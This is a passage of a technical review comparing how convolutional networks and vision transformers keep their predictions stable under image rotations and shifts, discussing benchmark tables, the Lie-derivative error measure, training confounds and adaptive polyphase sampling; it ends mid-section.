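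Larger shifts can also affect recognition by moving an object to a different part of the image. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) found that vision-language models recognise objects near the edges of an image better than objects in the middle. A model could have this kind of positional bias even if one-pixel shifts do not affect it.

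## How do the two architectures compare when the image is only rotated?

Convolution and attention keep labels about equally stable under rotation when the rest of the network is the same. Plain ViTs lose slightly more accuracy than ResNets that do equally well on upright images, and the difference starts to show at about 10 degrees. The evidence is weaker than for shifts because most experiments use steps of 5 degrees or more, several report results only as curves, and no one seems to have searched both families for the worst angle without also shifting the image.

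### Each patch gets its own shift

When a picture turns by an angle $\theta$ about its centre, a point at distance $r$ from the centre ends up

$$2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

away from where it was. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the middle of an edge moves 16 pixels, a whole patch of a ViT/16, at just over 8 degrees. The corners move that far at slightly less than 6 degrees.

Rotating an image shifts the content of neighbouring patches in a ViT/16 by different amounts. At 5 degrees, the shifts of two neighbouring patches differ by 1.4 pixels, and these differences add up across the image. From about 4 degrees on, the row of patches through the centre contains every vertical misalignment that a shift could cause. The content of each patch also turns, but at 5 degrees this moves even the patch's corners by only one pixel relative to its centre, so within a single patch a small rotation is much like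 a shift. Moving the whole grid can undo a shift of the whole image, but not a rotation, because the content of each patch shifts differently.

Convolution offers no guarantee either. Write $R_\theta x$ for the rotated picture and $w * x$ for the map that a filter $w$ produces. Ignoring the pixel grid and the borders,

$$w * (R_\theta x) = R_\theta\big[(R_{-\theta}w) * x\big].$$

When an image is rotated, a convolutional filter produces a rotated copy of the map that the same filter, turned the opposite way, would have produced from the original image. The turned filter is identical to the unturned one at every angle only if it is circularly symmetric, and a filter for vertical edges is not. Specialised CNNs and transformers avoid this problem by computing their features at several orientations, but their memory use grows in proportion to the number of angles, as Tuggener, Stadelmann and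 Schmidhuber (2023) point out in *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*.

### Accuracy lost at each angle

Maheshwari, whose 2022 shift results appear above, also rotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points. Each loss is averaged over both directions of rotation, except at 5 degrees, where only one direction has a figure.

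| Rotation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 76.13% | 76.56% | 78.31% | 78.05% |
| 5° | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10° | 1.63 | 2.15 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 25° | 6.69 | 7.43 | 5.12 | 5.34 |
| 45° | 15.08 | 16.71 | 12.52 | 13.39 |
| 90° | 26.21 | 29.92 | 24.89 | 26.47 |

The four networks form two pairs, each with a ResNet and a ViT of nearly equal accuracy. At 5 degrees, the two families lose about the same amount of accuracy. From 10 degrees on, each ViT loses more than the ResNet in its pair, though for the larger pair the gap at 10 degrees is only about 55 images out of 50,000. The ResNets and the ViTs come from different software collections, so differences in training could easily account for gaps of this size. As with shifts, some predicted labels also changed without affecting the net losses.

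Rotating an image can reduce accuracy more than shifting it, even when the shift moves the pixels at least as far on average. In a 224-pixel-wide image, a 10-degree rotation moves the average pixel by about 15 pixels, while a 10% shift moves every pixel by 22. Yet the rotation reduces ViT-B/16's accuracy more than twice as much as the shift does, and ResNet-50's about 1.6 times as much.

### InternImage and its rivals

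Wang, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *InternImage*, measured consistency instead of accuracy. InternImage is a CNN built on deformable convolution, in which the network chooses where each filter samples its input. For one group of channels, the output at position $p_0$ is

$$y(p_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w\, m_k\, x(p_0 + p_k + \Delta p_k).$$

The $p_k$ are the nine positions of an ordinary 3 by 3 filter. The network computes the offsets $\Delta p_k$ and the weights $m_k$ from the image, so the sampling points can follow a tilted edge. However, the architecture doesn't force the points to rotate with the image, so the network has to learn to rotate them.

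In an appendix, Wang, Dai and colleagues used three tests to compare the smallest InternImage with ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and PVTv2-B2, which are similar in size. PVTv2-B2 is a transformer in which every token attends to a coarser version of the whole feature map.

| Test | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, share of labels kept | 0 to 64 pixels | InternImage best, then ConvNeXt, PVTv2 and Swin |
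| Rotation, share of labels kept | 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 5 | All similar at small angles, InternImage clearly ahead above 10 degrees |
| Scaling, agreement of detected object boxes | 0.25 to 3 times the original size | All sensitive to shrinking, InternImage ahead when enlarging |

For shifts, both CNNs did better than both transformers. For rotation, Wang, Dai and colleagues do not rank the other three networks, so the test shows an advantage for InternImage but gives little evidence about how CNNs and transformers compare in general. All four networks performed similarly at small rotations, but that range includes only two rotated settings, 5 and 10 degrees. The scaling test used object detectors, which draw a box around each object. It converted the boxes found in the resized picture back to the original size and compared them with the boxes found in the original picture.

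Wang, Dai and colleagues tested their own model, InternImage, against its competitors and published the results as curves, without a table. InternImage is also more accurate than its competitors on ordinary images (84.9% at the base size, compared with 83.8% for ConvNeXt), and label stability tends to rise with accuracy.

### Swapping only the mixing step

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test in *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks*. They built one common network and changed only the module that mixes information between positions. They compared the ordinary convolution of ConvNeXt, the deformable convolution of InternImage, the attention modules of Swin and PVT, and halo attention, in which each window of tokens also uses information from a border around it. They trained every version on ImageNet for 300 epochs and distorted the training images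 in the same ways, though batch sizes and learning rates differed.

Under rotations of up to 45 degrees, deformable convolution kept the same label for the most images. The other four modules were comparable, with halo attention slightly ahead above 30 degrees. Ordinary convolution therefore had no advantage over attention. Deformable convolution and halo attention were also the two most accurate modules at every network size, so part of their lead may come from accuracy. Early in training, deformable convolution was no more stable than most of the others, and it learned its stability from the data.

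Under shifts, by contrast, both convolutions kept more labels unchanged than the attention modules overall. PVT's attention did worst, whereas Swin had come last in the InternImage comparison. The original Swin reduces resolution by merging non-overlapping blocks of tokens, while the shared network uses overlapping filters, so the merging may partly explain Swin's poor result in that comparison.

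This experiment isolates attention from convolution, but it doesn't test the 16-pixel patch grid, because every version starts with small overlapping convolutions. It also doesn't independently confirm InternImage's lead, since several people, including Jifeng Dai and Xiaowei Hu, worked on both papers.

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared versions of ConvNeXt and Swin trained on the same data with the same procedure. As a simulated camera circled an object, ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin at most angles. But a moving camera reveals new sides of the object and changes the lighting, so this is a different problem from rotating a flat picture. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that the best networks handle rotation in the plane of the picture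 better than rotation in depth.

### Blur, corners or the angle itself?

Rotating a test image tilts its content, blurs it through interpolation, and leaves the corners empty. Maheshwari's figures help separate these effects, although the paper does not state the interpolation method or what fills the corners.

Blur from bilinear interpolation cannot explain why ResNet-50's loss rises from 0.6 points at 5 degrees to 6.7 points at 25 degrees, because the blur is about equally strong at both angles. At a fraction $a$ of the way between two pixels, interpolation multiplies the contrast of the finest stripes, one pixel dark and one pixel light, by $|1-2a|$. In a picture 224 pixels wide, even a 1-degree rotation produces all fractions from 0 to 1, so the finest stripes lose half their contrast on average, as they do at 25 degrees. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels lose at most 8% of their contrast,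 so coarse detail barely changes.

The empty share of a square frame is

$$1 - \frac{2}{1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta}$$

for angles up to 90 degrees. It rises only from 14% at 25 degrees to 17% at 45 degrees, while the loss of accuracy more than doubles for all four networks. At 90 degrees the corners are full again and interpolation is unnecessary, yet the loss is greatest. At large angles, the tilted content must therefore cause most of the errors.

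A quarter turn also maps the patch grid of a square picture onto itself, yet ViT-B/16 still loses 30 points, almost four more than ResNet-50. Misaligned patches cannot explain that gap, so they are not needed to explain the smaller gaps at 25 and 45 degrees either. At 5 degrees, where the total loss is under one point, blur and corners could account for much of it, and no comparison of ViTs and CNNs seems to have separated their effects from that of the angle. Turning each picture by a small angle and back would be a control, since it blurs the picture but leaves it upright.

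### Rotation without visible corners

Tuggener and colleagues removed the corner problem by masking every image to a circle in training and testing. They trained eight CNNs and a ViT-B/16 from scratch on ImageNet, then rotated the test images through 360 degrees in 2-degree steps. The table shows the average accuracy over all angles for six of the nine networks, with that average as a share of accuracy on upright images in brackets.

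| Network | Upright | Rotated, after upright training | Rotated, after rotated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 43.3% (62%) | 59.8% (86%) |
| EfficientNet-b2 (CNN) | 69.2% | 46.7% (67%) | 61.2% (88%) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 53.7% (70%) | 67.3% (88%) |
| ResNet-152 | 77.9% | 55.2% (71%) | 73.0% (94%) |
| ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | 78.5% | 57.1% (73%) | 72.8% (93%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.1% | 45.9% (66%) | 50.3% (73%) |

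When trained on upright images, the ViT handles rotation better than one of the two CNNs that match its accuracy and worse than the other. The two families also perform similarly when the rotated images have no empty corners and training includes no other distortions. But training on rotated images helped the ViT far less than it helped any CNN. Tuggener and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's greater need for training examples, which is consistent with its weak results when trained on ImageNet alone. The results are averaged over the full circle, so they provide little information about rotations below 30 degrees, and the paper's curves by angle omit the ViT.

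To rule out effects from the rotation software, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven ImageNet pictures, turned the prints by hand in steps of 30 degrees and photographed them. ResNet-50 labeled 57% of the 84 photographs correctly. It recognized a dog at most angles but a bell only when it was upright. Tuggener and colleagues suggest that this is because dogs appear in more varied postures in the training pictures. Consistent with this explanation, CNNs trained on Stanford Cars, where nearly every car stands level, failed almost completely at rotations beyond 20 degrees.

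Tuggener and colleagues gave each trained network a small module that estimates the picture's angle and turns it upright before the network classifies it. This raised average accuracy over all angles to 97 or 98% of the accuracy on upright pictures, for both the ViT and the CNNs. The method needs two passes through the network, and it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on upright pictures from 76.5% to 75.1%. Maheshwari reports that a 5-degree rotation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.6 points, so correcting small tilts may reduce accuracy more than the tilts themselves do.

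*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) adds a small network that makes the encoder's output vectors nearly invariant to rotation, without changing the picture itself. This raised accuracy on rotated pictures from 88.2% to 94.8% for CLIP and from 48.6% to 70.1% for a ResNet-50. The two models were trained very differently, so the gap between their scores can't be used to compare the architectures.

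### Positional encodings under rotation

When an image is rotated by a quarter turn, the turned content of the patches is a more likely cause of a ViT's errors than positional encoding, although the rotation also moves content to places with different position vectors. In the segmentation test in *What DINO saw*, a version of DINOv2 without positional encoding lost about as much overlap as the original, with its score falling from 0.757 to 0.436. The score of another version, which used an encoding based on the distance between tokens (ALiBi), fell from 0.769 to 0.445.

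Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, propose that a different encoding can make a ViT more stable. Their encoding, simPE, uses no coordinates. It compares every pair of tokens with a similarity function $\kappa$ and processes the resulting table further with a function $\Phi$:

$$S_{ij} = \kappa(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{simPE}(X) = \Phi(S(X)).$$

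They prove that simPE cannot change abruptly. If the $N$ tokens have bounded length, and $\kappa$ and $\Phi$ change at limited rates $L_\kappa$ and $L_\Phi$, then for any two sets of tokens $X$ and $Y$,

$$\|\mathrm{simPE}(X) - \mathrm{simPE}(Y)\| \le 2 L_\Phi L_\kappa \sqrt{N}\;\|X - Y\|.$$

Setting $Y = RX$, where $R$ is a rotation, gives a bound proportional to the angle. This bound limits change but does not guarantee invariance, and Santomauro and colleagues do not estimate the constants.

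In this theorem, $R$ rotates the token vectors in their 256-dimensional space, whereas rotating an image moves content between patches and tilts it within them. For example, if $\kappa$ is the dot product, rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so simPE stays the same. Rotating the image would still change simPE. For image rotations, the theorem implies only that the encoding changes little if the tokens change little.

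This kind of stability also can't explain an advantage over an ordinary ViT's learned encoding. Learned position vectors don't change when the image rotates, so they are perfectly stable by the theorem's standard.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Santomauro and colleagues trained a small ViT with four layers and 16-pixel patches on upright pictures only, once with each encoding. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent for simPE, then for the learned encoding. A dash marks an angle they did not test.

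| Test pictures | 5° | 10° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows (which way they point) | 99.5 / 98.0 | 97.0 / 74.5 | 89.5 / 65.5 | – | – |
| Digits | – | – | 86.2 / 66.3 | 56.9 / 34.4 | 31.5 / 12.0 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 84.7 / 76.7 | 77.6 / 70.8 | 64.6 / 58.2 | 23.8 / 32.8 | – |
| Simple shapes | – | – | 97.3 / 76.8 | 81.0 / 72.3 | 63.5 / 69.8 |

simPE did better at every angle up to 15 degrees, but the learned encoding overtook it on clothing at 30 degrees and on shapes at 45. The tables contain no accuracies for upright pictures, so part of the 8-point lead on clothing at 5 degrees may have existed before any rotation. The arrow accuracies are all multiples of 0.5 points, which would fit 200 test pictures better than the 4,000 the paper describes. Gaps of 20 points or more would still be well outside the noise. The results suggest that the choice of encoding can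 matter for a small ViT on simple pictures. Whether it matters for a large ViT on photographs, or brings a ViT closer to a CNN, is open, because the experiment included neither.

### Image encoders tested in 2026

The most recent test covers only transformers. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated drawings of letters and compared each encoder's output vectors before and after. They tested CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (another encoder trained on captioned pictures) and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The characters were black on white, so the rotation left no visible corners. For all four encoders, the vectors stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and then became less so, with the largest drop in similarity for DINOv2. A larger drop doesn't necessarily mean more changed labels, because encoders differ in how far apart they place different characters.

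Even when an encoder produces similar vectors for an image and its rotated copy, a vision-language model may fail to recognise that they match. Qiu and colleagues showed the full models pairs of characters and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other, with rotations from 10 to 90 degrees. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for only 2% of the true pairs, although its encoder was among the more stable ones. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55%. With photographs rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99%. This task requires a model to notice a rotation, whereas a stable classifier only has to ignore it, so these percentages can't replace the missing comparison of current encoders with CNNs.

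## Do larger models, more data and augmentation reduce the sensitivity?

Training on random crops makes a network much less sensitive to shifts. Larger models and more training data usually help too, in transformers as well as CNNs. None of these makes a network fully invariant. For example, OpenCLIP was trained on two billion images, and a one-pixel shift still changes some of its predicted labels.

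Azulay and Weiss call invariance partial if it holds only for patterns like those in the training set, and they argue that CNNs have only this kind. Their example of full invariance is a classifier that uses only the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in an image but not where its crests lie. Architecture can in principle provide full invariance, but learning from examples guarantees partial invariance at most. Partial invariance may still be enough in practice if the training images resemble those the classifier will be used on.

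In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) tested whether augmentation, the random alteration of training images, can replace built-in invariance. Gunasekar also suggests that with very large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors", but the experiments use small datasets and so do not test this.

### Training with and without shifted pictures

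Gunasekar trained five networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels). Three were versions of ResNet-18, a small CNN. The first used batch normalisation, which rescales feature maps with averages stored during training. The second used group normalisation, which computes the averages from the current picture. The third had Zhang's anti-aliasing filters, which blur each map before a stride. The other two networks were CaiT, a deeper variant of the ViT, and ResMLP, which cuts the picture into patches but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention.

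Each CIFAR picture is 32 pixels wide. Gunasekar placed it in the middle of a 48-pixel canvas filled with the average training colour and enlarged the canvas to 224 pixels. For the test, Gunasekar moved the picture to each of the 17 × 17 = 289 positions on the canvas, up to 8 pixels from the centre in each direction. The whole picture always stayed in the frame, and the networks had been trained on the same kind of canvas.

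The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the networks on centred CIFAR-10 images. The "advanced" mixture adds random distortions, erased rectangles and blended pairs of images.

| Training pictures | ResNet-18, batch norm. | ResNet-18, anti-aliased | CaiT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.85 | 92.55 | 77.58 | 79.99 |
| Mirror images and crops of up to 4 pixels | 96.10 | 95.63 | 87.69 | 87.73 |
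| Advanced, without shifts | 96.35 | 96.98 | 95.09 | 91.90 |
| Advanced, with crops of up to 4 pixels | 97.74 | 97.77 | 97.25 | 96.03 |

Without augmentation, the CNNs lost about 10% of their accuracy at the worst image position, and the other two networks lost as much as 30 to 50%. The accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 90.85% to 81.82% with batch normalisation, but only from 91.48% to 87.97% with group normalisation. Gunasekar suspects that the averages stored by batch normalisation no longer fit once the images are shifted.

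Crops of up to 4 pixels made the CNNs nearly insensitive to shifts. The accuracy of the group-normalised ResNet-18 stayed between 95.63% and 95.96% at all 289 positions, including shifts twice as large as any in training. Even single-pixel crops were almost enough. CaiT and ResMLP also became much more robust with small crops, but larger crops helped them further. With the full advanced mixture, CaiT did about as well as the CNNs on CIFAR, while ResMLP began to fall behind once the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to 10 or 12 pixels. On TinyImageNet, where the test shifts reached 16 pixels in each direction, the CNNs remained robust over the whole range, CaiT up to a combined shift of 20 pixels, and ResMLP up to 14.

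The third row of the table shows that, without any shifted training pictures, the advanced mixture raised CaiT's accuracy from 77.58% to 95.09% but barely improved its robustness to shifts. An accurate transformer can therefore still depend heavily on position if its training pictures always showed objects in the same place.

All these shifts are large by the time they reach the network, because enlarging a 48-pixel canvas to 224 pixels turns a one-pixel shift into 4.7 pixels and an 8-pixel shift into 37. The enlarged pictures are also smooth, with little of the fine detail that makes patch tokens change. Good results here are therefore weak evidence that a network can handle a one-pixel shift of a detailed photograph.

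The patch grid may also explain part of CaiT's success at shift distances it was not trained on. Standard CaiT uses 16-pixel patches. Training crops of up to 4 pixels give nine positions along each axis, and each position aligns the enlarged picture differently with the grid. By coincidence, every larger test shift on CIFAR comes within 0.7 pixels of one of those nine alignments. For example, a 7-pixel shift moves the enlarged picture by 32.7 pixels, which is two patches and 0.7 pixels. CaiT therefore had to recognise familiar tokens in new places, but the larger shifts rarely divided the object into patches in a new way.

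Gunasekar measured average accuracy at each position. As the earlier crop-shift tests showed, this average can stay steady even when a network's labels for individual images change. The measure is also designed to allow a network to depend on position, so a network with a separate cat detector for every place on the canvas would pass.

### Measuring the slope of the output

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, went to the other extreme and measured how a network responds to a vanishingly small shift. Let $T_t x$ be the picture $x$ shifted by $t$ in some direction, and $f(x)$ the list of probabilities that the network gives to the $K$ classes. If the network is invariant, $f(T_t x)$ does not depend on $t$, so its derivative is zero. The Lie derivative is the actual value of this derivative at $t = 0$, and the local equivariance error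 (LEE) is its average squared size:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt} f(T_t x)\Big|_{t=0}, \qquad \mathrm{LEE}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x \big\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\big\|^2.$$

For a layer $F$ whose output map should shift with the image, Gruver and colleagues shift the output back and take the derivative of $T_{-t}F(T_t x)$ with respect to the shift distance $t$. They use bilinear interpolation to shift images by fractions of a pixel, and they measure shifts as a fraction of image width so that networks with different input sizes are comparable. The same definition works for rotation, with an angle in place of the distance.

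They applied the measure to 410 trained ImageNet classifiers, from early CNNs such as VGG to ViT, Swin and patch-based networks without attention. The error fell as accuracy rose. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between the families, and many transformers had a lower error than many CNNs. The same pattern held for rotation and shearing, and in two tests with larger movements, one that counted label changes after a 10-pixel shift and one that measured changes in the output under random shifts of up to 5 pixels.

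Part of the link with accuracy may come from using probabilities. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between their scores and $p$ the probability of the first. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If a shift moves the scores of two networks at these probabilities equally, the more confident network's probability changes about 21 times more slowly, and LEE squares that ratio. More accurate networks also tend to be more confident, so they could have lower LEE without having steadier features. The result would still matter in practice, since a confident label is harder to change.

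### Which layers cause the error

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so Gruver and colleagues could divide a network's error among its layers. For layers $f_1, \dots, f_N$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{NN}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} df_{N:i+1}\;\mathcal{L}f_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}f_i$ is the error that layer $i$ introduces and $df_{N:i+1}$ describes how much the later layers amplify or dampen it.

In ViTs, the patch embedding contributed the most error, and the rest was spread fairly evenly over the normalisation, the attention and the small per-token networks. In CNNs, much of the error came from downsampling and the pointwise nonlinearities. These are the modules that theory predicts will fail under shifts by part of a token. Despite the patch embedding's contribution, a ViT's total error is no larger than that of a CNN of equal accuracy.

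For ResNet-50, the division among layers was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which points to aliasing as the common cause. Gruver and colleagues also prove how much error aliasing creates. Suppose a signal contains components with $n$ periods across its width and strength $H_n$, and sampling makes each look like a component with $\mathrm{Alias}(n)$ periods. For a shift in direction $v$, the squared error is

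$$(2\pi)^2 v^2 \sum_n H_n^2\,\big(\mathrm{Alias}(n)-n\big)^2.$$

If a pattern with 60 periods is sampled at 100 points, the samples look like a pattern with 40 periods running the other way. When the original moves a small distance to the right, the sampled pattern moves one and a half times that distance to the left, much as wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards. A pattern with 30 periods keeps its true form and adds nothing to the error.

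Each layer's share is approximate. Gruver and colleagues averaged the shares over only 20 images and plotted the size of each contribution without its sign, although contributions with opposite signs can cancel in the total.

### Why a small slope does not guarantee a stable label

A derivative describes a network's response only to very small movements of the original picture. In a two-class example, network A's probability for the correct class swings between 0.4 and 0.8 as the picture moves, with a period of 16 pixels, while network B's swings between 0.58 and 0.62, with a period of one pixel. If both swings are sine waves, B's average squared slope is about two and a half times A's, so LEE would rank B as less stable, even though B never changes its label and A chooses the wrong class whenever its probability for the correct one falls below 0.5.

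A ripple like B's is plausible because interpolation blurs an image when it is shifted by a fraction of a pixel, but not when it is shifted by whole pixels. The ripple would not show up in a test that uses only whole-pixel shifts.

LEE also averages over pictures, so it can miss the rare shifts that determine worst-case stability. The 10-pixel test suggests that the trend with accuracy also holds for labels, but it uses only one distance per picture and does not search for the worst one. The study reports no worst-case figure for any of the 410 models.

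### Pre-training and recipes as confounds

Training can change a network's LEE as much as its architecture does. Gruver and colleagues compared three versions of ResNeXt-50, a CNN almost identical to ResNet-50, that differ only in training. One version used a newer recipe that blends training images and pastes parts of one into another. This lowered the error, though it has no obvious connection to shifts, and so did learning from additional unlabelled images. Gruver and colleagues describe these gains as similar to the gain from adding anti-aliasing filters, but elsewhere they say that training and scale matter much more than the filters. They show the results only as plots. Either way, when a transformer and a CNN are trained with different recipes, the difference in their LEE is partly due to the training.

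Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, show how large this confound can be. They tested unusual pictures, the reliability of a network's confidence and the detection of unfamiliar objects, but not shifts or rotations. They criticise an earlier comparison in which the transformers had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and the CNNs had not. When they gave both families this pre-training, no architecture was consistently best.

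Their results on the hard pictures of ImageNet-A show the size of the effect.

| Model | Trained on ImageNet only | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 35.79% | 52.63% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 34.39% | 49.88% |

Pre-training added 15 to 17 points, while the two architectures differed by less than 3. Comparing a pre-trained Swin-B with a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet would show a 14-point lead for the transformer, although ConvNeXt-B is ahead when both models are pre-trained and when neither is.

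Preparing the test pictures differently can also reverse a ranking. With the standard procedure, a ResNet-50 designed for large-scale pre-training scored 10.97% on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/16 scored 24.17%. When Pinto and colleagues prepared the pictures as the software library recommends for each model, the ResNet scored 26.89% and the ViT 23.31%. In shift tests, resizing also changes the effective size of the shift, as it did for LLaVA.

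One remedy is to train both families the same way. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared ResNet-50 with the small version of DeiT, which has a similar number of parameters and nearly the same accuracy. When the CNN was trained with the transformer's methods, both resisted attacks on pixel values about equally well. The transformer did better on unusual pictures, which the paper attributes to attention. Pinto and colleagues object that the study put DeiT at a disadvantage by cutting its training from 300 to 100 epochs and removing some of its augmentation. They also point to ConvNeXt, which does well on unusual pictures without attention.

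Their solution is to use the best recipe for each model. This suits someone choosing a model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe. The LEE comparison has the same limitation, because its 410 classifiers come from many teams. It found no difference between architectures at equal accuracy, but that result describes the models people have trained so far, and a controlled experiment could still find a difference.

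### What "scale" combines

Shifman and Weiss quote Gunasekar's remark about dataset size and argue against it by citing the one-pixel failures of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, reported above, which persist despite enormous training sets. The two studies are compatible because Gunasekar found that average accuracy can survive large shifts, while Shifman and Weiss counted how often individual predictions changed after small ones. Their results show that scale doesn't remove the sensitivity, but it may still reduce it. Testing this would require varying the scale of a single architecture, where "scale" can mean more parameters, more images, more augmentation or smaller patches.

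Gruver and colleagues found that larger models had lower error within both the XCiT family of transformers and the EfficientNet family of CNNs. This is the best evidence that size itself helps. Across families, however, parameter count is a poor guide. According to Pinto and colleagues, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32 both have a little over 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about 61 billion arithmetic operations per image and ViT-L/32 about 15 billion. One of the ResNets they tested has ten times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B but is less accurate.

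For a large ResMLP, training on more images lowered the LEE with the architecture unchanged. The benefit may not extend to other kinds of images. In the models Gruver and colleagues examined, the error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on tissue slides and retinal photographs. CNNs and ViTs showed similar gaps, so a CNN's convolutions did not prevent the error from rising on unfamiliar images. This pattern fits Azulay and Weiss's account of partial invariance.

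Pre-training can also help a transformer learn rotation. Gruver and colleagues took a ViT that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of photographs and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated by every angle. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. Error rates for networks with rotation built in ranged from 2.28% for an early design to 0.68% for the best. The ViT that Tuggener and colleagues trained from scratch on rotated ImageNet pictures did much worse relative to CNNs, so pre-training may have mattered. However, digits are a far easier task, and the digit training set covered the full circle.

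**Augmentation.** Random crops vary where objects appear without requiring new images. Small crops made the CIFAR CNNs nearly insensitive to position, even with only 50,000 training images. Most large models already train on random crops, so ordinary cropping has not removed their remaining failures.

ViTs with 16-pixel patches did better in the worst-case searches described earlier, but their finer grid required more computation. No study appears to have varied each of the four factors separately and searched for the worst shift.

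### Penalising changes during training

Augmentation asks only for the correct label at each position. Consistency regularisation goes further by penalising any difference between the outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Suppose two small random shifts $a$ and $b$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. To first order,

$$f(T_a x) - f(T_b x) \approx (a-b)\,\mathcal{L}f(x),$$

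and since the average of $(a-b)^2$ is $2\sigma^2$, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(T_a x) - f(T_b x)\big\|^2 \approx 2\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\big\|^2.$$

For small shifts, this training method minimises the same quantity that LEE measures, as Gruver and colleagues prove in a more general form. It can use unlabelled pictures, but it has to accompany ordinary training on labels because a network that ignored its input would have no penalty. Because the method averages over random shifts, it can leave rare failures in place. *Invariance-inducing regularization*, the 2019 study with the grid of 7,500 combinations, addressed this by applying its penalty to the worst transformations instead.

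Gruver and colleagues give the derivation but do not test the penalty on their models. No one seems to have trained a ViT and a CNN with the same shift penalty and compared their worst cases.

### Newer encoders

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of encoders with up to 7 billion parameters and compares them with SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. The large version scored more than six points higher than DINOv2 in segmentation on ADE20K. A model with almost ten times fewer parameters performed almost as well as the largest, which is another reason to doubt parameter count as a measure of scale. The paper examines whether features remain stable when the image resolution changes, which is different from shifting the image. There seem to be no published tests of whether a one-pixel shift changes the labels predicted with DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, so Ercan's comparison of patch-grid offsets remains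 the closest available evidence.

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) tested much larger displacements by pasting a picture at different places in a composite image and comparing its features with those of a matching caption. The similarity stayed nearly constant in all five vision-language models tested. Their encoders therefore preserve the general content wherever it appears, but individual labels could still change even when the average similarity is steady.

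*What DINO saw* suggests that the sensitivity also depends on the classifier placed on top of the encoder. A classifier trained on enough images can average out the traces of position in the features. With few labelled examples, as is common in materials science, it may treat those traces as content.

Models' answers to questions about images are still unstable in the 2026 results. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested four separate sets of 3,500 images from SeedBench and found that shifts changed at least one answer for about 16 to 17% of images. Padding or cropping the edges had about the same effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees in either direction, which changed answers for 30% of image-question pairs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 17% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The larger model was also more stable under shifts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely more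 stable under rotation than the 7B model, at 15% and 16%.

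## Does letting the image choose the patch grid remove the sensitivity?

Letting the image choose the grid removes the sensitivity to cyclic shifts by whole pixels in both CNNs and transformers, except in rare cases where candidate grids tie. Under crop shifts, which are closer to what a moving camera produces, it has raised consistency on ImageNet by less than one percentage point.

### Choosing a sampling grid in a CNN

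A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second row and column. It could start at an even or odd row and an even or odd column, which makes four possible grids, but an ordinary layer always uses the same one. A cyclic shift by one pixel moves each set of samples to a different grid, so the layer keeps a different set.

Chaman and Dokmanic's remedy in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* is adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). "Polyphase components" is the signal-processing name for the sets of samples on the different grids. For a map $x$ and a stride $s$, the layer lists all $s^2$ of them and keeps the one with the largest norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values:

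$$y_{ij}(n_1, n_2) = x(sn_1 + i,\; sn_2 + j), \qquad (i^*, j^*) = \underset{0 \le i,j < s}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \|y_{ij}\|_2.$$

The max-pooling example from earlier shows the effect. The table splits each map, before the stride, into its two possible sets of samples.

| Signal | Map before the stride | First grid | Second grid | Kept by APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 | 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 | 0,1,0,1 | 1,1,1,1 | 1,1,1,1 |
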